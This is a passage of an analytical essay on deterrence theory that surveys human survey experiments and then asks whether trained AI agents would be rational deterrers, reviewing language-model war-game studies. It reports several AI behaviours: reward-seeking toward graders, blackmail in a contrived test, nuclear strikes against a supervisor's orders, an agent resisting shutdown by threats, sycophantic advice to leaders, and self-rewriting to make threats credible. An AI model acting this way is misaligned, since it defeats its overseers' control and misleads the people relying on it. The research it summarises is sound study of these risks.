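The theory assumes that people become less willing to resist as the losses from resisting grow. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) tested this on 1,761 Americans recruited online, who read about a tense dispute between the United States and China over access to the East China Sea. One fifth read nothing more, while another fifth read that China had shot down an American military plane and killed the pilot. The researchers then asked how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

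| Respondents willing to | No incident | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic costs | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

The researchers also told half of the respondents that the United States was militarily superior to China in the area and the other half that it was inferior. This difference in power should have mattered a great deal if respondents were mainly weighing the likely outcome of a war, but the effect of the attack was six to ten times as large. But respondents could easily have skimmed past a single sentence about military strength, so the comparison may understate how much power matters.

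The hardening could be rational, since people can learn about an attacker from an attack, and respondents who read about the attack did come to see China's intentions as more aggressive. To remove this effect, the researchers told two other groups that a Chinese pilot had flown dangerously close to an American plane several times. One group read that the planes narrowly missed, and the other that they collided by chance and the American pilot died. The two groups held similar beliefs about China's intentions and strength, yet support for using force was 46 percent after the near miss and 58 percent after the collision. Willingness to accept economic costs also rose, from 58 to 66 percent. Tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war rose too, but by little enough that the increases could have been due to chance.

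The last group read that an American pilot had died in a storm on a routine patrol. This death had no detectable effect, so people were not simply trying to justify a loss their country had already suffered. Dafoe and colleagues think harm from a rival puts a country's honour and its reputation for standing firm at stake. They do not try to separate the two, because a calculated concern for reputation and an angry attachment to honour usually lead to the same behaviour.

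A rational model can represent this result. Suppose the target values backing down at 0 before the incident and at −40 afterwards, because backing down would now look like submission. If an unresisted gain is worth 100 and a war is worth −100, the chance of resistance needed to deter the target rises from 50 percent to (100 + 40)/200, or 70 percent. The experiment therefore supports the critics' claim that coercion can make its target harder to deter, but it does not show whether the target is acting irrationally.

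A pilot's death is also very different from a warning, and *The Psychology of Coercion Failure*, by Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman, tests the effect of threats more directly. In survey experiments on Americans, they compared how people responded to a choice when an adversary imposed it by threat and when the same choice arose without a threat. People resisted more when they faced a threat. Powers and Altman attribute this to reactance, the urge to defy anyone who tries to restrict one's freedom to choose. Reactance is probably a greater problem for coercive diplomacy, which demands a visible change of course, than for general deterrence, under which a rival can do nothing and claim that it never meant to attack.

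The participants in both studies were members of the public, and leaders may be better at holding back. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, but Kennedy resisted pressure from military commanders to strike back. Dafoe and colleagues also list incidents in which an apology seems to have reduced the danger, including the 2001 collision between an American and a Chinese plane near Hainan.

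### How far officials resemble the public

In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a crisis and randomly varied what they heard about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected serious political consequences for going against the public. This evidence from people who hold office supports Lebow and Stein's complaint that deterrence theories had left out domestic politics. It does not show that the politicians judged the military risks badly, since a leader can see a danger clearly and still give in to voters.

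Many other findings come only from students or online volunteers. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that such samples are acceptable when a theory claims to apply to everyone, as rational choice theory usually does, but are a problem where elites are known to differ. They cite Burcu Bayram's survey of German parliamentarians on obeying international law, whose results she reproduced with college students. They also report that experienced elites tend to be better strategic bargainers than ordinary people and more prone to overconfidence.

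Kertzer's *Re-assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2021) combined results from 162 pairs of experimental treatments, with each pair testing the same treatment on political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from the elites' demographic traits, such as education and sex, rather than from special expertise. This makes it more likely that officials react to coercion as the public does, but most of the paired experiments were not about military threats.

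Officials seem to be overconfident too. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) draws on more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 NATO member and partner countries. When these officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 percent of the time. People in the older experiments that Jervis had cited did better, though the tasks differed. They were right about 75 percent of the time when they felt 90 percent sure.

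An error of this size matters more when war would be worse. Suppose a leader is 90 percent sure that the defender will give way, when only 60 percent is justified. The leader values the defender giving way at 100 and not attacking at 0. If war is worth −100, attacking seems to be worth 90 − 10 = 80 and is really worth 60 − 40 = 20, so the leader would attack either way. If war is worth −300, attacking seems to be worth 90 − 30 = 60 but is really worth 60 − 120 = −60, so the leader would attack only because of the error.

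Friedman's study is strong evidence against the assumption that officials' errors are small or cancel out. It is weaker evidence about self-deception, because the officials had little to gain from being wrong on most questions. Two minutes of training also noticeably improved their judgments, which suggests ordinary error, because someone who needs a belief to justify a painful choice would probably not give it up that easily.

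### Whether groups correct their members

Deterrence theory is about states, so a rationalist can accept that individuals are biased and reply that governments correct those biases. Powell asked the psychologists how to get from findings about individuals to a national decision. Hafner-Burton and colleagues take seriously the possibility that governments correct individual biases. Rival departments argue, staff collect information, and procedures slow decisions down, so a government's policy may be more rational than any of the people who made it.

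Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested a simple version of this idea in three large experiments. They took the notion of a hawkish bias from Kahneman and Renshon, who argued in *Hawkish Biases* that many common errors push leaders toward suspicion and aggression. One such error is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because their adversary made it. In a study from the 1980s, 90 percent of Americans thought an arms-reduction plan was fair or favourable to their country when told it came from Reagan, but only 44 percent did when told it came from Gorbachev. The group experiments covered reactive devaluation, the tendency to see harmful acts as intentional, and the tendency to take risks to avoid losses.

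Groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. It made no significant difference whether a leader decided after hearing the others or the members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to disagree.

Discussion might not help if advisers share a bias. Suppose the true chance of resistance is 70 percent, and advisers' estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20 points. In the starting case, where a challenger attacks if its estimate is below 50 percent, a single adviser would wrongly favour attack about 16 percent of the time. If five advisers with independent errors average their estimates, the group would do so only about 1 percent of the time. Now suppose that all five also share a bias that lowers their estimates by 30 points. A single adviser would favour attack about 69 percent of the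 time, but the group would do so about 87 percent of the time, because averaging removes the chance overestimates that might have prevented the attack.

This result weakens both the argument that institutions make the rational model hold and the hope that Downs and George placed in better deliberation. The Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) reports that, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Kertzer thought Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion was going worse than expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to prevent this.

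A few people discussing an invented scenario are a poor substitute for a government because they have no intelligence service, no professional staff and no departments with an interest in proving each other wrong. Who is in the group may also matter more than the procedure it follows. Elizabeth Saunders compared the decisions of George H. W. Bush in the Gulf War of 1991 and George W. Bush in the Iraq War of 2003. She argues that an inexperienced president depends more on experienced advisers but is less able to check their work, which gives the advisers less reason to gather and analyse information carefully. A comparison of two wars cannot isolate the effect of experience, because the two cases also differed in other ways, but her argument suggests why the same kind of meeting might correct errors under one leader and reinforce them under another.

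### A rationalist answer: How States Think

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato reject most of the psychological case in *How States Think* (2023). They argue that states are rational most of the time, but they do not mean that leaders maximise expected utility. They think international politics is too uncertain for anyone to know the probabilities needed to do that, so leaders have to rely on theories about how the world works. They consider a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory, meaning one with realistic assumptions, sound logic and substantial evidence, and if it emerges from deliberation in which participants debate the options freely before someone decides.

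By this standard, rationality depends on how leaders reached a decision, so a rational policy can fail. Mearsheimer and Rosato also chose difficult cases. They examined ten decisions that other scholars had often called irrational, including Germany's in 1914 and Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor, and found all ten rational. If governments decided rationally in these cases, they probably do so in quieter times too. Biases that appear in laboratory gambles might also have little effect on officials who argue about policy in terms of theories.

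Under this definition, the book classes four other decisions as nonrational, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. It attributes the invasion to poor deliberation and to two theories that its authors consider discredited: that the United States could create democracies by force, and that change in one country would spread to its neighbours. The deliberation test would probably also count against Nehru's government in 1962, which took an operation away from a commander who called it unrealistic, and against the Argentine junta, which kept its diplomats and intelligence agencies out of the decision to invade.

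Requiring a credible theory excludes much less, because credible theories can recommend opposite policies. A government can cite the deterrence model to justify reinforcing a disputed border or the spiral model to justify withdrawing troops, and both models have respectable evidence behind them. Leaders who want a war for other reasons can therefore usually find a credible theory that supports it, and the definition does not depend on why they chose that theory.

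Testing whether leaders debated openly and relied on a sound theory does not show whether they estimated the risks well. Ministers who had convinced themselves that the defender would give way could debate openly and at length, appeal to a sound theory about the balance of power, and attack. They would pass both tests while making the error that Lebow and Stein described. Japan in 1941 is a difficult case for this reason. Its leaders debated for months and had a plausible theory about their declining power, but neither fact explains why they expected the United States to accept defeat and negotiate.

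Mearsheimer and Rosato open their book with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which they consider rational because Russian leaders feared NATO expansion and acted on a familiar balance-of-power theory. Kertzer's comment on Putin instead concerns how much risk a leader will accept once a war is going badly. Both accounts could be right, so calling the invasion rational in Mearsheimer and Rosato's sense is of little help in predicting what Russia would do next.

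The experiments also give reason to doubt that deliberation corrects bias. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, groups that deliberated were as biased as individuals. Rathbun and colleagues, whose work on deterrence and gut feeling appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in June 2026, think that evolution gave people their intuitive preference for retaliation and standing firm. If they are right, a cabinet may debate at length and still defend a threat that its members favoured from the start.

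Mearsheimer and Rosato's claim is easier to satisfy than the one Achen and Snidal defended, though it is not true by definition. The older theory predicts that a challenger will hold back if the expected utility of attacking is low enough. The newer one only classifies the process that produced the choice, and it drops the probabilities that the older prediction depended on. Mearsheimer and Rosato also concede to the critics that how leaders think is what matters. For a fair test, researchers would have to list the credible theories and the signs of real deliberation in advance, and coders would have to apply those lists without knowing how each decision turned out. The sample would have to include decisions against going to war, because fourteen famous cases cannot establish what states do most of the time.

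## Would training make artificial agents rational deterrers?

Critics of deterrence theory blamed its failures largely on distress, wishful thinking and domestic political trouble, and an artificial agent might have none of these. Some AI researchers also argue that training pushes agents toward the consistent choices that Achen and Snidal's theory requires. If both points are right, the theory could describe artificial agents better than it has described governments.

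### The case for yes

Developers train an agent by rewarding it for reaching goals, and an agent whose choices conflict wastes resources it could use to reach them. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson examines how such conflicts let others exploit an agent. Suppose an agent prefers site A to site B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to move to a site it likes better. If it starts with A, it pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A, losing $3 and gaining nothing. Because this habit lowers the agent's reward, training should tend to remove it.

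Jervis thought that presidents face too few crises to become good at handling them through practice. A system trained by self-play, in which it plays a game against copies of itself, can go through millions of simulated crises and get a score after each. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that such training moves from simple policies that score far below the best possible to complex ones that come close, and confirms this in a small simulated world. The argument that practice makes actors behave as if they calculated is therefore stronger for these systems than for presidents, if the real dispute resembles the game.

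An artificial agent also has no election to lose, and no obvious reason to feel the distress that Janis and Mann thought led to defensive avoidance. It may be able to show a rival its code, or bind itself to a promise by handing control to a program it cannot change. In the bargaining model, these abilities would reduce two of the main causes of war, private information and commitment problems.

### From exploitation to expected utility

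According to the usual money-pump argument, others could exploit an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem proves this.

One theorem that people cite, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent's choices fit expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

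- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options does not change which one the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could not be outweighed.

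The theorem contains nothing about exploitation. Gustafsson used money pumps to defend all four of its conditions, but his arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness, which Thornley thinks an agent can safely violate.

An agent violates completeness if it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar, whereas someone who was indifferent would take the egg and the dollar. Suppose a challenger has such a gap between attacking and waiting, because it has no fixed rate for trading territory against lives. The defender then brings up another battalion, which makes attacking slightly worse. An indifferent challenger would now hold back, but one with a gap might attack anyway. The inequality was mainly useful for predicting the direction in which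 each change pushes a challenger, but a small change may have no effect on a challenger with a gap.

Gaps in an agent's preferences could leave it open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers 60 percent of a disputed valley to 50 percent but has no preference between war and either share. It could turn down 60 percent in favour of war, then call off the war for 50 percent, ending up with less than it first refused. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent would refuse the 50 percent and fight. It would avoid exploitation without acting against its preferences, but a rival unaware of the first offer could not foresee the war.

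Thornley's argument shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show that training produces such agents. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also gives a reason to treat a very capable machine as a maximiser even if it is slightly inconsistent, since people couldn't spot inconsistencies that the machine itself found too hard to compute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that maximising expected utility may not be worth the computation it takes. It adds that little can be inferred about an agent's goals from coherence alone. Jervis made much the same complaint about deterrence theory, which has to take an actor's values from outside the theory.

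Developers may not want agents that maximise expected utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI systems need incomplete preferences and must rank some goals so far above others that no amount of the lower goal makes up for losing the higher one. This ranking violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If an agent put avoiding nuclear war above everything else, the slightest chance of nuclear retaliation would deter it, but nobody would believe its own nuclear threats.

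### What training rewards

An agent may succeed in training without having sound judgment in a rare crisis. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how training changes traits that nobody is trying to reward. In a small simulation that rewarded agents only for the quality of their actions, a trait became more common if it happened to accompany good actions and rarer if it accompanied bad ones.

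Suppose an agent bluffs in 20 of every 100 practice negotiations, earning 0.8 on average when it bluffs and 0.6 when it does not. If training makes each behaviour more or less common in proportion to what it earns, the share of bluffing rises to

$$\frac{20 \times 0.8}{20 \times 0.8 + 80 \times 0.6} = 25\%.$$

The simulation also showed that training cannot change a trait that never shows in an agent's actions. If an agent never faces a nuclear ultimatum in training, training cannot directly correct how it would respond to one. But the simulation used a simple table of actions, whereas a neural network carries habits from one situation to another. So an agent might bluff in a nuclear crisis because bluffing worked when it haggled over prices.

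Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure such pressures when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. One is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and produces it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare.

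Evidence on whether training makes real models seek reward is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers taught four versions of OpenAI's o3, from different stages of one training run, that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in Olmo 3, an open model. A reward-seeker could be perfectly consistent and still be hard to deter, because it might not care if a defender threatened its territory.

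Language models also learn from human writing before they learn from rewards, so we can't assume that they have no fear or pride. A toy model in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how tendencies with a head start can grow during later training. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example responses but not from rewards. Unlike other models, it showed negative emotion, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the training data often worked poorly. The blackmail came largely from the model that had written the example responses. A model that has learned to write like an angry person may also have learned to make decisions like one, although emotional language may not affect a model's decisions.

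### The four assumptions applied to AI

According to Lebow and Stein, deterrence theories assume that challengers are instrumentally rational, take risks for gain, face no domestic constraints and know that they are the challengers. How well these assumptions fit an artificial agent depends on the kind of agent.

| | System trained by self-play | Language model told to play a state | Autonomous agent with its own goals |
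|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable preferences** | Likely, within the game | Partly, and they may vary between answers | Depends on how it acquired its goals |
| **Attitude to risk** | Follows from the scoring rule | A mixture of human writing and later training | May depend on whether copies of it would survive |
| **Domestic constraints** | None, unless the game includes them | Instructions, and whatever its graders rewarded | Developers who can retrain it or shut it down |
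| **Who is the challenger** | The rules decide | The prompt may give only one side's view | Its view may differ from its developers' |

Researchers have mostly tested the stability of language models' preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer preference cycles, and a single utility function fitted their choices better.

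Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. Models met this standard in 59.5 percent of cases on average, and the best model did so in 80.1 percent. A single small dip counted as a failure, and models mostly chose statements more often as they became more attractive. Letting the models reason first helped more than size did. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 rose from 25 to 58 percent with reasoning, while the largest scored 41 percent without it. If these results carry over to crises, a large concession would probably make such a model less likely to attack, but a small one might occasionally make it more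 likely to.

Some of the inconsistency may come from several sets of preferences inside one model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models whom a runaway car should hit, among other questions. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain such cycles, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. The researchers compare a model to a parliament, which recalls Jervis's point that a government can have inconsistent preferences even when each minister's preferences are consistent. A single answer to a rival might reflect only one of the model's rankings.

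A model's stated preferences may also have little influence on how it acts. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that a utility ranking predicted about 94 percent of seven models' choices between outcomes. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. A threat works by putting something the target values at risk, so a defender should not assume that asking a model what it values will reveal what to threaten. But deterrence requires only that the target choose between attacking and holding back, and the ranking did predict the models' choices.

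An agent's attitude to risk depends partly on how its designers score it. Suppose an agent needs at least 50 points to pass a training exercise. Compromising always earns 40 points, while attacking has a 20 percent chance of earning 60 and an 80 percent chance of earning nothing. Attacking averages only 12 points, but it is the agent's only chance of passing. A pass mark can therefore produce something like a need-driven challenge in an agent that feels no desperation.

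Selection among copies could have the opposite effect. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses an evolutionary model in which all copies of an agent face the same situation at once, and selection favours whatever makes their number grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a cautious policy multiplies the copies by 1.1 each generation, while a gamble has an even chance of tripling them or cutting them to a fifth. The gamble has the higher average growth, multiplying them by 1.6. But after one good generation and one bad one, the gamblers are down to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of their original number, while the cautious copies have grown to 1.21 times theirs. If each copy's outcome were independent, the gamblers would grow faster. Selection should therefore encourage caution about disasters that would hit every copy, as a major war might, but not about the loss of a single copy.

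Language models could order an attack by chance because they usually choose their words partly at random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this gives every possible word some chance, so a model is never guaranteed to stay within the options it was offered. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of ordering an attack each time someone consults it has a 63 percent chance of ordering at least one attack over 1,000 independent consultations. Schelling's risky threats needed an accident from outside the players' choices, but here the accident could come from the agent's own random choice of words. Its operators could remove this source of chance by making it always choose the most likely word.

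Artificial agents have no electorate, but they have developers and principals (the people or organisations they act for). An agent that negotiates for a government takes on that government's need to win back a province before an election. An agent that advises a leader could also reproduce motivated bias without feeling distress. If training rewarded answers that users liked, the agent might tell a leader who wants to attack that the defender will probably give way. The leader's dislike of the status quo would then affect the estimate of resistance, as it does in Janis and Mann's account.

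Machines would find it no easier than people do to agree on who is the challenger. If two governments gave copies of the same model the same facts and instructed each to defend national territory, each copy would treat the other as the aggressor. A self-play system avoids this problem only because its designers have assigned the roles. An autonomous agent may also disagree with its own developers about who is the challenger. If it resists being shut down, they will see a challenge to their control, while the agent may treat the shutdown as the attack and its own threats as deterrence.

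### Why two rational agents could still fight

Some agents could avoid war by proving their strength. In the earlier example of mutual optimism, B went to war with a strong A because B could not tell whether A was strong or weak. If a strong A could prove its strength, it would do so to get an offer of 0.6. B would take silence as a sign of weakness and offer 0.3, which a weak A would accept, so there would be no war in either case. Copies of one model would also start with similar beliefs, so they would have less to disagree about.

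However, a rival has to know that the code it inspects will make the decision, and a developer can replace the model after the inspection. Machines would also face the problem Japan had in 1904, because an agent whose strength depends on surprise loses that strength by revealing its plan.

Binding promises would help prevent war when power is shifting. In the example of preventive war, B attacked because A would be stronger the following year. If A could hand the division of the province to a program that nobody could change, A could guarantee B 70 percent in both years, and B would have no reason to attack.

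An agent that can bind itself to promises can also make binding threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an advanced AI might modify its own utility function, in a way others could at least partly observe, to get better at making threats and resisting blackmail. A defender that would rather lose a valley than fight could make its threat credible by rewriting itself to prefer fighting. Zagare (2023) cites Schelling's paradox that complete rationality, or a reputation for it, sometimes doesn't help a deterrer, and an agent that could rewrite itself could deliberately act on this. But the challenger could rewrite itself to ignore threats. If each rewrote itself before seeing the other's change, they would fight.

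Rational agents may also have no way to decide which of them should give way. In Chicken, either side can win while the other yields, and both results are equilibria. Two copies of the same agent, with nothing to distinguish their positions, would have to choose at random. If the ranks from 4 to 1 are utilities, cooperating and defecting are equally good when the other side defects half the time. Each copy therefore defects half the time, so both defect in a quarter of their disputes, and each averages 2.5. If they tossed a coin to decide who would yield, they would never fight and each would average 3.

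Agents trained separately might learn different customs for dividing disputed land. Suppose two agents each demand a share of a province. If the shares add up to more than 1, they go to war, which is worth 0.4 to each. The first agent has learned from playing against its own copies to demand half. The second has learned that whoever already holds the land gets 0.55 and the rival gets 0.45. Each custom is an equilibrium among agents that share it. But if the second agent holds the land, it demands 0.55 while the first demands 0.5, so they fight.

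Lebow and Stein quote the game theorist Barry O'Neill, who thought it was an empirical question whether players adopt the beliefs an equilibrium requires. For artificial agents, the answer depends partly on whom they trained against and whether their developers agreed on a custom beforehand. Miller and colleagues suggest that competition might eventually give advanced AIs nearly the same utility function. Having similar utility functions would not determine which agent should yield, since the two drivers in Chicken already have identical payoffs.

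## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how artificial agents handle threats by having language models play the leaders of rival states. In the best-known early games, from 2024, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran fictional countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear ones were rare. In a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

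Both rational and deluded leaders can escalate, so escalation alone does not support either side of the deterrence debate. To tell the two kinds of leader apart, researchers need to know what each player believed about its rival when it acted.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament among OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led State Alpha, which had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which had a much larger army. Alpha was the challenger in every game.

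Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each option a score, such as 80 for a major conventional assault, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

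The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead won the game outright. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. Payne calls the other nine open-ended, although they had a 40-turn limit that was disclosed to the models.

| | Open-ended games, won–lost | Deadline games, won–lost | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Average forecast of its rival's action |
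|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 6 points too high |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 43 points too low |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 55 points too high |

The win–loss records leave out the games that models played against themselves. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. The models never chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing badly. Their most conciliatory choice, made about 7 percent of the time, was to return their forces to their starting positions.

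Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The simulation randomly replaced some nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones, and these accidents turned two lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make actions more aggressive, and that Payne's totals include these accidents. By its calculation, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions. This is compatible with nuclear use in nearly every game, because a player with a 5 percent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn has a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns.

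### Whether the threats failed

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included warnings and alerts as well as strikes. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and King's College London's *Shall we play a game* apply the 25 percent to actual nuclear use, for which Payne's paper gives 18 percent in one place and 4 out of 28 cases in another.

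These figures lack a baseline because Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. The 25 percent rate for nuclear threats would suggest that they worked fairly well if the conventional rate were 10 percent, but that they made matters worse if it were 40 percent.

The scoring also gave the models little reason to back down. A player that answered a nuclear strike with restraint lost territory automatically, while destroyed cities did not count against either side's score. All-out nuclear war ended the game as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. In perfect deterrence theory's terms, the threats were often not capable, because a player that wanted to win could do better by fighting a nuclear war than by holding back. A rational player would behave much as these models did. The results do show that any aversion the models had to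 nuclear weapons was too weak to override the aim of winning, at least in a game.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulated nuclear conflicts that most often resulted in stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining, and rarely in decisive victories. In Payne's tournament, every game between different models had a winner, so its decisive endings may come partly from the rules.

### Credibility and the speed of escalation

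Payne also claims that credibility can speed up a conflict and links this to Lebow's criticism of deterrence theory. The evidence comes from the games in which each model played itself.

| Pair | Rated credibility | Scenario | First nuclear-level move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude against Claude** | High | Rising power challenges a declining one | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| **GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2** | High | Allies test a leader's resolve | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
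| **Gemini against Gemini** | Low | Race for scarce minerals | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The claim fits the Claude game, in which two credible players escalated quickly. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The pair with low credibility made a nuclear-level move first. Each pair played only one game, and each game used a different scenario, so the comparison cannot show that credibility made a difference.

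The link to Lebow is also loose. He argued that desperate leaders attack despite credible threats, which does not imply that credibility provokes them. The spiral model is probably the closest idea in the older debate.

Part of the confusion arises because Payne's models rated whether a rival's actions matched its words and stated goals, not only whether it would carry out a threat. GPT-5.2 scored well in open-ended games because it promised restraint and then showed it. Its rivals learned they could safely take territory from it. Payne calls this an inversion of deterrence, but Achen and Snidal's theory predicts it, since a challenger should attack when it expects little resistance.

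The models reasoned about their reputations. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At higher levels, it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. But its reputation did not make its explicit threats much more effective. Opponents de-escalated after 29 percent of Claude's conditional threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's, although GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through. Claude made only 34 such threats, so its true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. Selection may also hide a difference, as in Fearon's account of crises. If Claude's reputation kept some rivals from provoking it, the ones it had to threaten would be unusually hard to deter.

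### When the players know the end is coming

GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale in the games with deadlines, and it used nuclear weapons in every one of them. In the mineral race, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited strike and won.

The game's rules are enough to explain this, although it looks like a need-driven challenge. A player that calculated perfectly and cared only about winning would look restrained for most of the game and reckless at the end. Suppose the player is behind and has a 40 percent chance of recovering by conventional means over the next ten turns. It should use a nuclear weapon only if that gives it a better than 40 percent chance of winning. On the last turn, its conventional chance is zero, so it should take any gamble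 that might work.

Prospect theory also predicts that a player facing a loss will gamble. Scoring players on how much territory they hold, not just on whether they win, would help separate the two explanations. A player that maximised its average territory would have no special reason to gamble when behind, but one that weighed losses as prospect theory describes would still gamble.

Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully isolate the effect of deadlines, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios. One scenario's prompt said that the side that struck first would probably survive. Another said that defeat would mean the end of their government and that "all options must be considered". These prompts could have made a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

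Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, varied a simple game one feature at a time. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games per version against copies of themselves. Every game could last at most ten periods, but the agents knew this in only one version.

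| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| **Length unknown** | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| **Three agents instead of two** | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| **Agents know there are ten periods** | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| **Agents can send messages** | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Knowing when the game would end led to war in every case. Sonnet changed the most, from no wars in 20 games to 20 wars in 20. The models often explained their choice by backward induction, working out the last move first. In period ten there is no future to protect, so both sides should attack. If war in period ten is certain, restraint in period nine cannot prevent it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to period one.

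This may be weaker support for the rational model than it looks, because the argument may not fit the game. It works in the textbook version, where play continues after an attack, but in Chupilkin's game an attack ends play, and the prompt does not explain whether payoffs add up over time. Suppose they do, with 4 for attacking alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual attack and 1 for being attacked. If both agents hold back in period nine and attack in period ten, each gets 3 + 2 = 5 over the two periods. An agent that attacks alone in period nine gets only 4, so it has no reason to attack early unless the other side might do so too. If only the final outcome counts, the usual argument holds. Some of the models may have repeated a familiar proof without working out whether it applied.

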